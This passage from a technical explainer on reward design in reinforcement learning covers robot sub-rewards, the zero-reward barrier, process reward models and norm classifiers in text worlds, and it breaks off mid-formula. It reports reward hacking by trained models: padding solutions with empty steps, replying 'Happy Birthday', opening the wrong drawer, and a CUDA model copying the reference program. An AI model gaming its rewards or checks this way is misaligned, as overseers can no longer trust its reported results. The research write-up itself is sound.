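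The developers also varied β at the default of about 2.4 subtasks:

| β | Total sub-reward at the demonstrators' pace (arithmetic) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 40.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 49.1% |
| 1.0 | 1.19 | 49.0% |
| 2.0 | 2.38 | 46.5% |

Across both experiments, the best results came from sub-reward totals between about 0.7 and 1.5, which are smaller than the terminal reward but not negligible. *TGRPO* (2025), on another way of training vision-language-action models, similarly warns that agents may concentrate on heavily rewarded subgoals and neglect the task as a whole. The results also depend on more than the total. A single subtask at β = 0.6 adds only 0.3 but raised the success rate to 45.9 percent, while 2.4 smaller sub-rewards with a similar total had no visible effect.

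### Robots that stood idle

In some attempts, robots trained with StructRL collected sub-rewards and then stood still until time ran out. Continuing to try would be a better policy under StructRL's rewards, because StructRL doesn't penalize movement and even a small chance of the terminal reward raises the expected return. But a robot that almost never completes the next subtask usually earns the same reward whether it tries or not. Training therefore does little to reinforce trying, which probably explains the idling.

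Giving larger rewards for faster completion only partly solves this problem. A subtask that takes five times as long as in the demonstrations earns 0.1 instead of 0.3, which discourages delay. But the formula reduces only rewards that the robot has yet to earn, and never below zero. A robot that has stopped attempting the next subtask therefore loses nothing by waiting. Once a robot has completed every subtask on the list, the formula has no further effect, and only the terminal reward remains.

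A time penalty would discourage idling. One comparison with StructRL used rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates task progress from camera images. GR00T-N1.5 received about 0.07 × (p − 1) for each chunk before success, where p is the estimated progress from 0 to 1. A robot that stops when p is 0.6 loses about 0.028 for each chunk it waits. Potential-based shaping would also discourage idling, as in the post office example.

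*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) instead uses estimated progress towards a language model's subgoals to set the critic's initial predictions of future reward. The robot does not receive these predictions as reward, so it has less to exploit. The reward at each step comes from the policy's certainty about its own actions, which could still create other unwanted incentives.

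### One total for the whole attempt

StructRL normally uses PPO, which allows each sub-reward to be assigned to the chunk of movement that earned it. It was also tested using GRPO, with all the rewards in an attempt added together. The baseline in the table, SimpleVLA-RL, uses GRPO with only a terminal reward.

| Method | GR00T-N1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward, GRPO | 41.5% | 41.9% |
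| Sub-rewards added up, GRPO | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Sub-rewards assigned to chunks, PPO | 49.1% | 45.8% |

Sub-rewards still helped when added up, but less than when assigned to chunks. The developers suggest the gain was smaller because GRPO does not credit individual movements, although other differences between PPO and GRPO could also have contributed.

### Limits of the evidence

The developers repeated their main comparisons three times but varied only the evaluation. A new training run could produce a better or worse robot, and the reported margins do not include this variation. One training run on RoboCasa365 takes about 1,536 GPU-hours, so repeating the training at each of the eight levels would take more than 12,000. The overall rise and fall is probably real because it is large and appears for short, medium and long tasks, but the exact best number of subtasks is much less certain.

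The results also depend on the language model that writes the list. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B lowered the success rate from 49.1 to 45.7 percent. Most of the loss was on the longest tasks, where the rate fell from 37.6 to 31.2 percent.

The robot's new skills did not transfer well to other long tasks. On 16 long tasks that were not part of its reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts, compared with 3.5 percent after imitation alone. Its success rate rose more on 65 tasks that require only one skill, from 17.0 to 20.5 percent.

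All the experiments took place in simulation, where a program can check exactly whether the chicken is in the bowl. A real robot would need cameras or other sensors to detect this. On LIBERO-Long, with rewards matched in size, Robometer's estimates from camera images led to success rates of 94.2 percent with GR00T-N1.5 and 93.0 percent with π0.5. StructRL's simulator checks led to 96.6 and 96.2 percent.

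Camera-based rewards can also teach a robot to do the wrong thing. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The table shows the change during training, in percentage points, in how often the robot succeeded and how often it opened the upper drawer instead.

| Source of the reward | Opened the correct drawer | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
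|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator check | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The change of 1.6 points could be due to chance. A designer who looked only at the success rate with Robometer would think training was going well. The problem also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies on a physical robot. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials after training with Robometer and in 10.0 percent after training with the simulator check.

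They explain this by noting that most failed attempts achieve very little and get a low score, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and gets a much higher score. Training therefore replaces some of the low-scoring failures with successes and others with attempts that open the wrong drawer.

A yes-or-no test based on the same model has this problem too. Robometer recommends treating a task as complete once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of attempts, this test accepted 89 percent of those with the wrong drawer but only 73 percent of the successful ones. If StructRL used such a test for a subtask, the robot could earn the sub-reward for the wrong drawer and unlock the subtasks in the next stage.

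Luo and colleagues largely solved the problem by scoring each attempt on altered images in which every object the command did not mention was back in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. A simulator can easily redraw the scene this way, but altering images from a real camera is harder.

### Sub-rewards on long and short tasks

Sub-rewards should help most on long tasks, where a robot rarely earns the terminal reward. The results for GR00T-N1.5 fit this expectation, but those for π0.5 do not. Compared with SimpleVLA-RL, StructRL raised the success rate of π0.5 by 4.5 points on the shortest tasks and by 2.2 points on the longest.

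*ERA* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) compares two benchmarks with tasks of different lengths. The agent is a three-billion-parameter language model that can also process images. In EB-ALFRED, it plans household jobs with commands such as "find an apple", and training attempts last up to 30 turns. In EB-Manipulation, it controls a robot arm directly for up to 15 turns, and the shortest tasks take four or five.

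The agent earns 4 points for completing a household job, 3 for completing a task with the arm, and 1 for each new subgoal. In the household jobs, a subgoal is a required condition, such as the apple being clean. For the arm, it is bringing the gripper close to a relevant object for the first time. A third reward depends on how the agent behaves. In the household jobs, the agent loses half a point for an impossible command, such as picking up an object while already holding another. When it controls the arm, it gains half a point each turn if its description of the scene is mostly right and loses half a point if the description is mostly wrong.

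The table gives success rates on types of task that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Reward | Household jobs | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 46% | 41.7% |
| Success and subgoals | 49% | 42.8% |
| Success and behaviour | 47% | 41.7% |
| All three | 60% | 43.8% |

Subgoal rewards alone raised the success rate by 3 points on the longer household jobs and by 1.1 points on the shorter tasks with the arm. Each benchmark had only about 100 test tasks, so both differences could be due to chance. The success rate on household jobs rose by 14 points only when subgoal and behaviour rewards were combined, and even this gain is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

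Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to task length. The quality of the subgoals may also matter. Cleaning an apple completes part of the job, while moving the gripper near an object only begins a movement. In this respect, the gripper subgoal resembles the early signals that reduced the success rate in the StructRL experiments.

Chen and colleagues advise designers to make the reward for success larger than all other rewards combined, but their own rewards do not always meet this standard. In a household task with four subgoals, the subgoals together earn as much as success. In tasks with the arm, an agent that describes the scene correctly on all 15 turns but never finishes can earn 7.5 points, while one that finishes on the fifth turn earns at most 2.5 points for descriptions and 3 for success. The agent can gain by taking longer because an accurate description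 is rewarded on every turn, while a subgoal is rewarded only once.

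## Language models rewarded for the answer or for each step

The kitchen robots could learn from a terminal reward because imitation had already taught them to complete some of their tasks. But a language model given problems well beyond its ability may fail on every attempt. With group normalisation, every attempt in a group of failures has an advantage of zero, so the update leaves the model unchanged.

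### How often a group has something to learn from

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of G attempts contains at least one success and at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% |
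| 20% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 33.7% |

With a 0.1 percent chance of success, about one group in 125 changes the model, so progress is slow at first, but each success makes the next one more likely. If the chance is zero, learning never starts, which Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) call the zero-reward barrier in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. In practice, a model also hits the barrier if its chance of success is so small that it never succeeds during training.

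*Part I* describes a training method called DAPO, which leaves out problems whose attempts all succeed or all fail, so each update uses only groups of attempts that differ in reward. The model still learns nothing about the problems it cannot solve.

The first rewarded answer may also be a cheat. *Kevin* (2025) trained language models to write CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. In early experiments, a model with seven billion parameters often copied or called the reference program it was supposed to replace. If one of eight attempts is a cheat like this and the other seven fail, its advantage is about 2.65, so training strongly reinforces it. The researchers switched to a model with 32 billion parameters, which could solve more of the tasks without cheating. It still sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch, an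 existing software library. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

### A path through a star graph

Prakash and Buvanesh studied the barrier with a puzzle that requires no outside knowledge. The puzzle uses a star graph, which has a centre and several branches of equal length. The model receives a list of the links between numbered nodes, the number of the centre, and the number of the node at the end of one branch. It must write the path from the centre to that end node. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the true path and 0 otherwise. In the hard version, the centre has ten branches and each path has ten nodes.

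They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation
- VinePPO, which estimates a separate advantage for each step of a solution
- Rewarding Progress, which adds a reward for steps that make it easier for a second policy, the prover, to finish the solution
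- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts and so encourages varied answers

The model never solved a hard graph with any of the four methods. All four worked on small graphs with three branches and three points per path, which the model could already solve about 20 percent of the time. On these small graphs, VinePPO needed fewer training iterations than Dr. GRPO, although each iteration took longer.

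VinePPO's difficulty comes from how it scores a step. The model completes the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, and the step's advantage is the increase in the estimated chance of success. If one of three continuations succeeds before the step and two of three succeed after it, the advantage is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. On the hard graphs, no continuation succeeded from any point, so every step had an advantage of 0. The estimated chance of success works like a potential, and a potential that is zero everywhere gives no extra reward. Sampling more continuations per step did not help.

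Rewarding Progress had the same problem, because its first prover was the best of four attempts by the original model. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers, which could solve about 65 and 85 percent of the hard graphs. With these provers, the step advantages were nonzero about 50 and 60 percent of the time, but the model still solved nothing. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step from which a skilled prover can reach the answer may not help a model that cannot continue in the same way.

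Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed for another reason. Its updates grow with the chance of failure, and when failure was almost certain, they became so large that the model again began repeating characters. Keeping the model closer to its original behaviour prevented the repetition, but the model still solved no hard graphs.

### Easier graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh then kept the simplest method, Dr. GRPO, and changed only the training problems. They tried several mixtures, each with equal numbers of every type of graph:

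| Easier graphs mixed with the hard ones | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| Five branches, five points per path | Solved about 85% |
| Two branches, five points per path | No help |
| Five branches, two points per path | No help |
| All three types | The model learned to solve them |

With only two branches, the model learned to try two and then answer, which rarely works when there are ten. With only two points per path, it learned to look up a single link in the list but never to turn back from a wrong branch. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

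The graphs with five branches and five points require the model to follow a branch to its end, return to the centre and try the next one. These skills carry over to larger graphs. A model trained only on these graphs could solve about 65 percent of the hard graphs.

It may be hard to tell in advance which easier problems teach the right skills. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty, since the useless graphs did no harm in the last mixture. But that mixture also contained the useful type, so the experiment does not show whether the other two types together would have been enough, with one teaching the model to follow long paths and the other to choose among many branches.

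Training on tasks of different difficulty is called a curriculum, whether the tasks come in order or all at once. Unlike decomposition, which splits up a single task, a curriculum splits up a distribution of tasks. In the graph experiment, the model still received only a terminal reward for a complete and correct path, which avoids many of the problems with sub-rewards. But a curriculum requires easier tasks that exercise the same skills, and the model must already solve some of them. A program can generate graphs of any size, but a difficult mathematical proof may have no easier version that uses the same idea.

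The experiment covers one small model and one puzzle. Prakash and Buvanesh also deliberately left out a common remedy, training the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Mathematics problems are well suited to rewarding part of a solution, because a solution usually consists of steps that a reader can check one by one. A designer can train a neural network to do the checking. An outcome reward model estimates how likely a solution is to end in the right answer, while a process reward model estimates whether each step is correct.

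In an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on the final answer was enough to make wrong answers rare and required fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or a model that approximated it, helped reduce errors in the reasoning. They recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete check of the result is available, and process feedback otherwise, such as when a pupil needs correct steps to learn from a solution.

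Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained reward models that differed only in their labels. The training data contained between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and a large process reward model supplied many of the labels. Some of the new models learned from a label for every step, some from the large model's single label for the whole solution, and some from a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and final-answer checks gave the worst, partly because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues caution that their problem set may exaggerate this weakness. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), the process reward model from Lightman and colleagues reached 78.2 percent accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

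In such tests, a language model writes many solutions and the reward model picks one. The language model does not change in response to the scores, so it cannot learn to exploit them, as it can during reinforcement learning.

The labels can also be wrong. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used dataset, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a language model complete the solution eight times from the end of a step and label the step correct if any completion reaches the right answer. If each completion from a correct step has a 10 percent chance of success, all eight fail with a probability of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and the step is wrongly labelled incorrect. A faulty step is labelled correct if even one completion corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer.

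### Solutions full of empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues used labels of this kind to train a process reward model, then added its scores to the reward for a correct answer. The language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, soon filled its solutions with short steps that contributed nothing. One solution began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and later included steps of a single word or an emoji. The step "nothing" scored 0.13. The solution earned a total of 146.42, and since a step can earn at most 1 point, it must have contained more than 140 steps.

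In their training runs, a correct answer was worth 5 points. Six empty steps scored at 0.9 each would have earned 5.4 points, more than solving the problem. A model can keep adding steps until it reaches the maximum answer length, whereas the robot in the post office can collect the stamps only once per form.

The table shows the accuracy on MATH when the model chose its most probable token at each point:

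| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Correct answer and sum of step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer and step scores with both | 31.44% |

Rewarding the sum of step scores made the model much worse than before training within one pass through the training problems. Normalising the scores only delayed the decline, as accuracy fell from 29.66 percent after the second pass to 12.36 percent after the fifth. The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because an estimate of correctness adds nothing when the exact result is available.

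Gao and colleagues propose two repairs, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then earn nothing and bad ones lose points, so the model cannot gain by adding steps. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing, because the reward for a correct answer already covers the end of the solution.

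Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the model then adds five padding steps that each score 0.9:

| Method | Three steps | With five padding steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clip with a threshold of 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Padding more than triples the sum, even though the faulty third step remains. It also raises the average by diluting the bad score. Gao and colleagues similarly found that adjusting the reward for solution length, or subtracting a constant for each step, could still favour repetitive solutions over correct ones.

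Delta works through a telescoping sum, like potential-based shaping. All the scores cancel except that of the first step, so the total does not depend on how many steps follow. In potential-based shaping, the remaining term belongs to the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, whereas in Delta it is the score of a step that the language model writes. The language model can therefore still gain by writing a first step that the reward model scores highly, but by at most 1 point, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

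With Clip and Delta together, the repaired scores were only 0.86 points better than the plain reward for a correct answer. Gao and colleagues found improvements on nearly all the other models they tested, which had up to seven billion parameters. Still, the evidence that unrepaired step scores do harm is much clearer than the evidence that repaired ones help.

### The worst step

One serious mistake usually makes a solution wrong, however good the other steps are. People who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions therefore often compare each solution's lowest step score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training in a method called PURE. The worst step and all the steps before it receive the lowest score as their return, and the steps after it receive zero.

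To put this into practice, PURE multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then adds up the results as usual. The weight is

exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

With T = 0.1, the value the researchers used, the three steps in the example have a weighted total of about 0.201. The five padding steps raise it only to 0.204.

Their own experiments with the ordinary sum failed in a different way. In one example, three steps that restated the problem and planned a solution were followed by six steps of calculation with several mistakes. The process reward model gave high scores to the planning and negative scores to the mistakes. With the sum, training made planning more probable and faulty calculation less probable, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, all nine steps became less probable, the first mistake most of all.

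Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured its average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | About 30% after 80 training steps |
| Final answer only | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score | 49.3% |
| Minimum step score, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

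Training with the sum collapsed after only 25 training steps. Training with the minimum reached the same accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set as training with the final-answer reward, in about 30 percent as many training steps. This comparison doesn't count the human labels needed to build the process reward model.

The best result is less impressive than it looks. Most of the difference between 48.3 and 53.3 percent comes from a single test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so that rise is nine more correct answers. The researchers also reported the best version of the model from each training run.

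A model can't raise the minimum step score by padding its solution, but it can sometimes do so by leaving out steps. When trained without any final answers to learn from, the model began after about 270 training steps to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each part of a solution using only the text up to that point, so its scores for these openings could not take into account that no solution followed. In another version, an unsuitable baseline for the advantage penalised solutions with many steps, and the model put everything into one very long step.

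Rewarding some final answers prevented the empty replies but not every failure. In a run with doubled step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. The process reward model did not detect the repetition either, because its training data contained no examples of it.

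### DeepSeek's decision to leave out step rewards

DeepSeek had already decided against process reward models when it developed DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek's researchers also concluded that a learned reward for steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model would complicate the whole process. They tried process reward models only early in the project. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they used rules and no neural reward models.

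*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a learned reward for helpfulness and reports that this also led to reward hacking. The language model found answers that the reward model rated highly but people would not prefer, which can hurt performance on complex reasoning.

DeepSeek's experience is compatible with the results from PURE, since Cheng and colleagues also saw reward hacking whenever they relied on step scores alone. They tested models of up to seven billion parameters on mathematics problems, where the steps are fairly easy to identify. DeepSeek-R1 has about 660 billion parameters and handles many other kinds of task.

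Later proposals try to keep the frequent feedback without making a learned score the main reward. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a language model can exploit systematic errors in a process reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned score with a program that checks whether each step has the declared form. This check requires no labels and confident wording doesn't affect it, but a step with the wrong number can still pass if its form is right.

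*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach. A model reads a solution, reasons about it, and predicts whether its outcome is correct. It earns a reward only for the prediction. Examining the individual steps tends to improve the prediction, so the model also learns to check steps without step labels. This should work best when the correctness of the steps determines the outcome and the model cannot predict the outcome without reasoning.

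### Starting success rates

Several experiments from 2026 compare sparse and dense rewards directly. The results depend a good deal on how often the model succeeds before training.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce an exact film quotation. With a sparse reward, a model earned points only if its output contained the whole quotation.

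| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

The largest model did worst because it never produced the quotation by chance. Even Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps before it improved. Clay and colleagues then gave Qwen3-1.7B a dense reward for partial matches, measured by the number of edits needed to turn its output into the quotation, and its success rate rose to nearly 50 percent. But the sparse reward worked better for models that had practised the quotation beforehand, probably because the dense reward was also high for near misses.

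The second task was a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The goal was to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, with one pair in common, so the answer is 117. For the dense reward, another language model judged the solution and gave more credit for each correct part, up to five parts.

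| Starting point | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained on the correct answer first | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained to avoid the correct answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

How well a model learns depends on more than its starting success rate. In the quotation experiment, Qwen2-7B began at 3.52 percent and learned the quotation almost perfectly, while a similar starting rate on the AIME problem in the middle column led to only 10.2 percent. The AIME starting rate is also uncertain, since 3.92 percent of 128 attempts is about five successes.

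The dense reward's success also seems to conflict with the star-graph results, where step rewards achieved nothing. The difference is probably due to how the step rewards were produced. VinePPO and Rewarding Progress estimated the value of a step from later successes. Clay and colleagues' judge worked from a known solution, so it could reward the first correct step before any attempt had reached the answer. The judge needed someone to supply that solution, though, and in this case training on the answer first and then using a sparse reward worked almost as well.

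The last row shows that partial credit does not always lead to the correct answer. The model's average dense reward rose to about 0.6 as it relearned parts of the solution, but it never got the answer right. The experiment tested the model on the same problem it had practised, so the 92.2 percent is little evidence of its ability to solve new ones.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, found a similar pattern with a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution:

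| Puzzle | Before reinforcement learning | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

In FlowFree, the player connects coloured dots with paths that must not cross and must fill the grid. The dense reward gave partial credit for keeping the dots in place, for connected regions of colour, for valid paths and for filling the grid. In the maze, where the model often succeeded from the start, the dense reward did not help. The maze reward multiplied a score for a connected path by a score for staying within the walls, so the model could not make up for walking through walls by reaching the exit.

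The sparse reward probably failed on FlowFree because the model solved a few easy puzzles fairly often and had almost no chance on the rest. Zhu and colleagues used groups of 16 videos. If every puzzle had had a 2.4 percent chance of success, about 32 percent of the groups would have contained at least one success, which should have been enough for the model to learn something.

In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained different results from two language models on the same task. They removed between two and eight paragraphs from a long document, shuffled them, and had the model put them back in order. The dense reward was the share of paragraphs in the right place, and the sparse reward required a perfect order. A model that guesses will order two paragraphs correctly half the time, but eight only once in 8! = 40,320 attempts.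 It will still put one of the eight in the right place on average, for a dense reward of 0.125. It cannot increase its reward by listing extra paragraphs, because any answer that omits or repeats a paragraph gets zero.

After training, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct did about equally well with either reward on a separate test of long documents, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did much worse with the sparse one. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made Qwen's training unstable. Training began with two paragraphs and worked up to eight, so even the models trained with the sparse reward had a curriculum to help them past early failures.

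Improvements after training do not always come from the reward. Clay and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on a narrow set of 100 mathematics problems, and its accuracy on mathematics tests still rose. They think the random rewards made the model more likely to give the answers it already gave most often, many of which were correct. When they did the same with OLMo 3, a model without this advantage, its accuracy on simple word problems fell from 86 to about 32 percent. Cheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B for their main comparison, so the differences between the rewards they tried are better evidence for PURE than the model's total improvement of about ten points.

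## Three text worlds with a task reward and a normative signal

The rewards for language models described so far all measured how well a model did its task. In 2021, Al Nahian and colleagues made an early attempt to also guide a reinforcement learning agent with a classifier for social norms. They built three text-based worlds and tried three ways of combining the classifier's scores with the task reward. In one world, the agent is a post office clerk that receives a score for good conduct, unrelated to the number of forms it stamps. No method worked best in every world, partly because the task rewards were given for different kinds of steps.

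### A classifier trained on a comic strip

The classifier learned from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that first appeared in 1946 and teaches young children how to behave. Goofus typically behaves badly and Gallant behaves well, so researchers can label every sentence about Gallant as normative and every sentence about Goofus as non-normative without judging each one. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, describe a collection of 1,387 texts from the strip, dating from 1995 to 2017. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a classifier cannot rely on the names. They acknowledge that the collection is small and that a binary label describes social values rather coarsely.

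The classifier comes from *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019). Al Nahian and colleagues cite an accuracy of up to 90 percent on the comics, and 83 and 85 percent on two other text collections without further training. The three text worlds may be harder still, because the classifier was not trained further for them either and they include bank robbery, which does not appear in the comics.

The classifier produces two raw scores for each action description. L⁺ measures its confidence that the action is normative, and L⁻ measures its confidence that the action is non-normative. Both scores can be positive or negative and have no fixed limits.

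The scores also depend on how a sentence is worded. To avoid influencing the results with their own wording, the researchers asked 50 people online to describe how someone in the agent's role would carry out each action. In an example from the questionnaire, "eat carrot" became "He ate the carrot but it was gross." The researchers kept three descriptions per action, and the program picks one at random whenever the agent acts, so the same action can receive different scores on different steps.

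### Sub-rewards and conflicts

In all three worlds, the agent moves between a few rooms and picks each action from a list of available commands. Every world divides the task into components with sub-rewards, but the norms conflict with the task differently in each.

| World | Task reward | Relation to the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | A large reward for joining a team meeting, and small ones for collecting sports gear, putting it on, going to the playground and finishing | The agent can help or interrupt teammates, but neither is necessary |
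| Superhero | Equal small rewards for learning about a bank robbery, for stopping it and for finishing the game | Violence leads to both sub-rewards by a shorter path than persuasion |
| Clerk | A small reward for each stamped form that counts, and a larger one for finishing | Each time the clerk helps or asks someone, one random form stops giving a reward |

In Playground World, an agent can earn the full task reward without doing anything good or bad to its teammates. In Superhero World, it can either beat an informant and shoot the robbers, or do the informant a favour and convince the robbers to surrender. Both paths lead to the full reward, but discounting makes the shorter one worth more. In Clerk World, the agent directly reduces what it can earn by helping others.

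### Annoying teammates and walking south

The researchers published the classifier's average scores for 36 actions. The table shows some of them, normalised to a common scale.

| Action | Normative score | Non-normative score |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Join the meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 |
| Avoid the meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 |
| Ask the informant | 0.333 | 0.294 |
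| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Prompt the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Aid someone in the post office | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| Wait | 0.368 | 0.235 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier rated annoying teammates as more normative than non-normative, and it scored avoiding the meeting higher than joining it. Only five of the 36 actions had a higher non-normative than normative score on average. These were beating the informant and walking east, north, south and west.

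Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier rarely rated an action as strongly normative or non-normative, even when it involved shooting someone, and that it wrongly scored some descriptions in Superhero World. The published averages suggest a more serious problem, which is that an agent could follow the scores perfectly and still treat its teammates badly. This is an inference from the table and not one of their conclusions.

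The normalised scores do not show exactly how strongly each action affected the agents, because the formulas use the raw scores.

### Multiplying the task reward

Two of the methods change the reward from which the agent learns. GG-pos (GG stands for Goofus and Gallant) multiplies the task reward by the normative score:

R = R_task × L⁺

GG-mix multiplies it by the difference between the two scores:

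R = R_task × (L⁺ − L⁻)

With GG-mix, an action receives zero reward if the classifier rates it as equally normative and non-normative. If the classifier rates it as mostly non-normative, a positive task reward becomes negative.

Both methods multiply the task reward by a normative term, so the agent receives no reward on a step without a task reward, however good or bad its behaviour. The way the task is divided into components therefore determines the steps on which the norm can affect the reward.

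Suppose a task takes four steps and the agent can do the second step politely or rudely. The second step has a normative score of 2 if done politely and −2 if done rudely, and each of the other steps has a score of 1. The task reward totals 1 point either way, and there is no discounting.

| When the task reward comes | Polite path | Rude path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the end | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 on every step | 1.25 | 0.25 |
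| 0.5 on steps 2 and 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 on steps 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

With a terminal reward, the agent has no reason to be polite. Four sub-rewards make the polite path worth 1 point more, and two well-placed sub-rewards make it worth 2 points more. But two sub-rewards in the wrong places have no effect on politeness. A designer who moves a sub-reward to a later step to make it easier to check might unknowingly remove the only incentive to be polite.

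If the agent instead earns the task reward plus 0.1 times the normative score, the polite path returns 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 and the rude path returns 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. These totals are the same for all four schemes in the table, because the normative part no longer depends on the task reward. However, the agent can now earn 0.2 each time it repeats the polite act. If it can do so ten times, it earns 2 points, twice the reward for the whole task, much as the bicycle agent earned more by circling than by reaching its goal. With a product, repeating the polite act earns nothing unless the agent can also earn the task reward again.

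The classifier's scores would make this problem worse. It rated 31 of the 36 actions as more normative than non-normative on average, so a sum based on the difference between the two scores would probably reward the agent for almost anything it did. The normalised difference is 0.133 for waiting and 0.110 for aiding someone in the post office, so an agent rewarded in proportion to it would get more for waiting than for helping.

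The formula for GG-mix implies that multiplying the two signals can also go wrong in tasks with negative rewards. If a collision has a task reward of −1 and the classifier's difference for it is −2, the agent receives a reward of −1 × −2 = 2, even though both signals are negative.

### Re-weighting the actions

The third method, GG-shaped, leaves the task reward unchanged and uses policy shaping. The agent's neural network gives every available action a raw score z. Normally, the program turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides eᶻ for each action by the total for all actions. GG-shaped first multiplies each raw score by the classifier's difference:

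z′ = z × (L⁺ − L⁻)

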